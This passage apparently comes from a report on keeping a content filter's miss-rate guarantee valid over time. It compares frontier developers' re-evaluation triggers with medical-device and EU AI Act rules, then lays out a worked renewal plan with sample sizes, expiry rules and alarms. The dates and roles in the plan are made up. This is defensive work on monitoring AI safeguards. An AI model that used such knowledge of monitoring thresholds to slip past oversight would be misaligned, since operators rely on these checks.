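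Frontier developers' safety policies have mostly tied new evaluations to signs that a model has become more capable. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of 2023 called for new evaluations whenever effective compute, a measure of training effort that accounts for better algorithms, had doubled. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* of 2024 aimed for evaluations at every sixfold increase and after every three months of progress in fine-tuning. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* of October 2024 used a fourfold increase or six months of accumulated improvements. All three companies have since revised these policies. OpenAI's 2025 version added a new-use trigger for significant changes in how an existing model is deployed, but with no numerical threshold. None of these triggers depends on a measured miss rate, so a safeguard could get much worse without triggering a new evaluation.

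| Rule | Numerical bound | Process |
| --- | --- | --- |
| US rule on HIV tests, described earlier | Yes, the regulation sets it | Clinical study before approval |
| US rule on imaging software | No | Documented change plan, independent test data, version history |
| Caption Health's authorised plan | Yes, set for this device | Tests of each new version, limits on reuse of test data |
| EU AI Act | No, the provider defines its own thresholds | Reassessment, monitoring, incident reports |
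| Developers' policies cited above | No miss-rate bound | New evaluations after growth in compute or, at OpenAI, changes in deployment |

### A renewal plan for the filter

The following plan uses the running example, with made-up dates and job titles. It reserves four of the five percentage points of δ for tests and one for version comparisons, and divides each part according to the 6/(π²t²) rule. The false-alarm probability is separate from δ, because a false alarm costs money while a wrong certificate lets prohibited requests through.

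| Item | Entry |
| --- | --- |
| System | Release 3.2, threshold 0.30, content policy version 4 |
| Limits | α = 1%; δ = 5% for all certificates together; 5% for any false suspension by the statistical alarm |
| Assumed drift | At most 0.05 percentage points a month |
| Sample | Random requests, labelled until reviewers have found 618 prohibited ones for the first attempt, 848 for the second and 983 for the third |
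| Result | No miss: valid for eight months. One miss: valid for (1% − bound) ÷ 0.05 points, in months. Two or more: no certificate |
| Dates | First sample from September 2026, expiry on 30 April 2027; second sample from March 2027 |
| Record | Hash of the plan published in August 2026; every attempt published, including failures |
| Amendments | Apply only to requests that arrive after publication |
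| Suspension | The filter keeps running at a threshold that flags twice as many requests; reviewers check the 25,000 highest-scoring passed requests each month; the operator withdraws the 1% claim until a new test succeeds |

| Trigger | Measured quantity and source | Threshold | Who decides | Consequence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Expiry | Time since the first day of the sample, from the certificate | Eight months, or less after a miss or an update | Automatic | Suspension unless a new test has succeeded |
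| Volume | Requests since that day, from server logs | Eight million | Automatic | Same as expiry |
| System change | Upper bound on newly missed positives, from running the new and the tested version on a month of requests | Any change that could pass a request the tested version flagged | Audit lead, outside the product team | Expiry moves forward one month per 0.05 points; no release if less than a month would remain |
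| New population or use | Requests from a new language, country or product, from server logs | 0.2% of all requests | Audit lead | Reviewers check everything the filter passes from that source until a new test includes it |
| Statistical alarm | Capital of the bet against 1%, from 10,000 randomly chosen requests a month | 5, then 20 | Automatic | At 5, labelling rises to 40,000 requests a month; at 20, suspension and a new test |
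| Serious incident | Confirmed serious harm after a passed request, from complaints and police reports | One case | Outside auditor, within two days | Search of the last month's requests; suspension if 20 similar misses turn up |

The first test requires about 123,600 labels, or 1,030 hours of work, and the second requires about 1,410 hours. A filter with a true miss rate of only 0.1% has a 54% chance of getting an eight-month certificate, a 33% chance of getting one that lasts about two months, and a 13% chance of getting none. Reviewers would spend most of the two-month certificate's term labelling.

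Updates also shorten the time a certificate remains valid. Even if the first comparison of the old and new versions finds no newly missed prohibited requests in a month of traffic, there could still be up to about five a month, so the certificate expires two months earlier. Comparing the versions on three months of stored requests reduces the loss to about three weeks.
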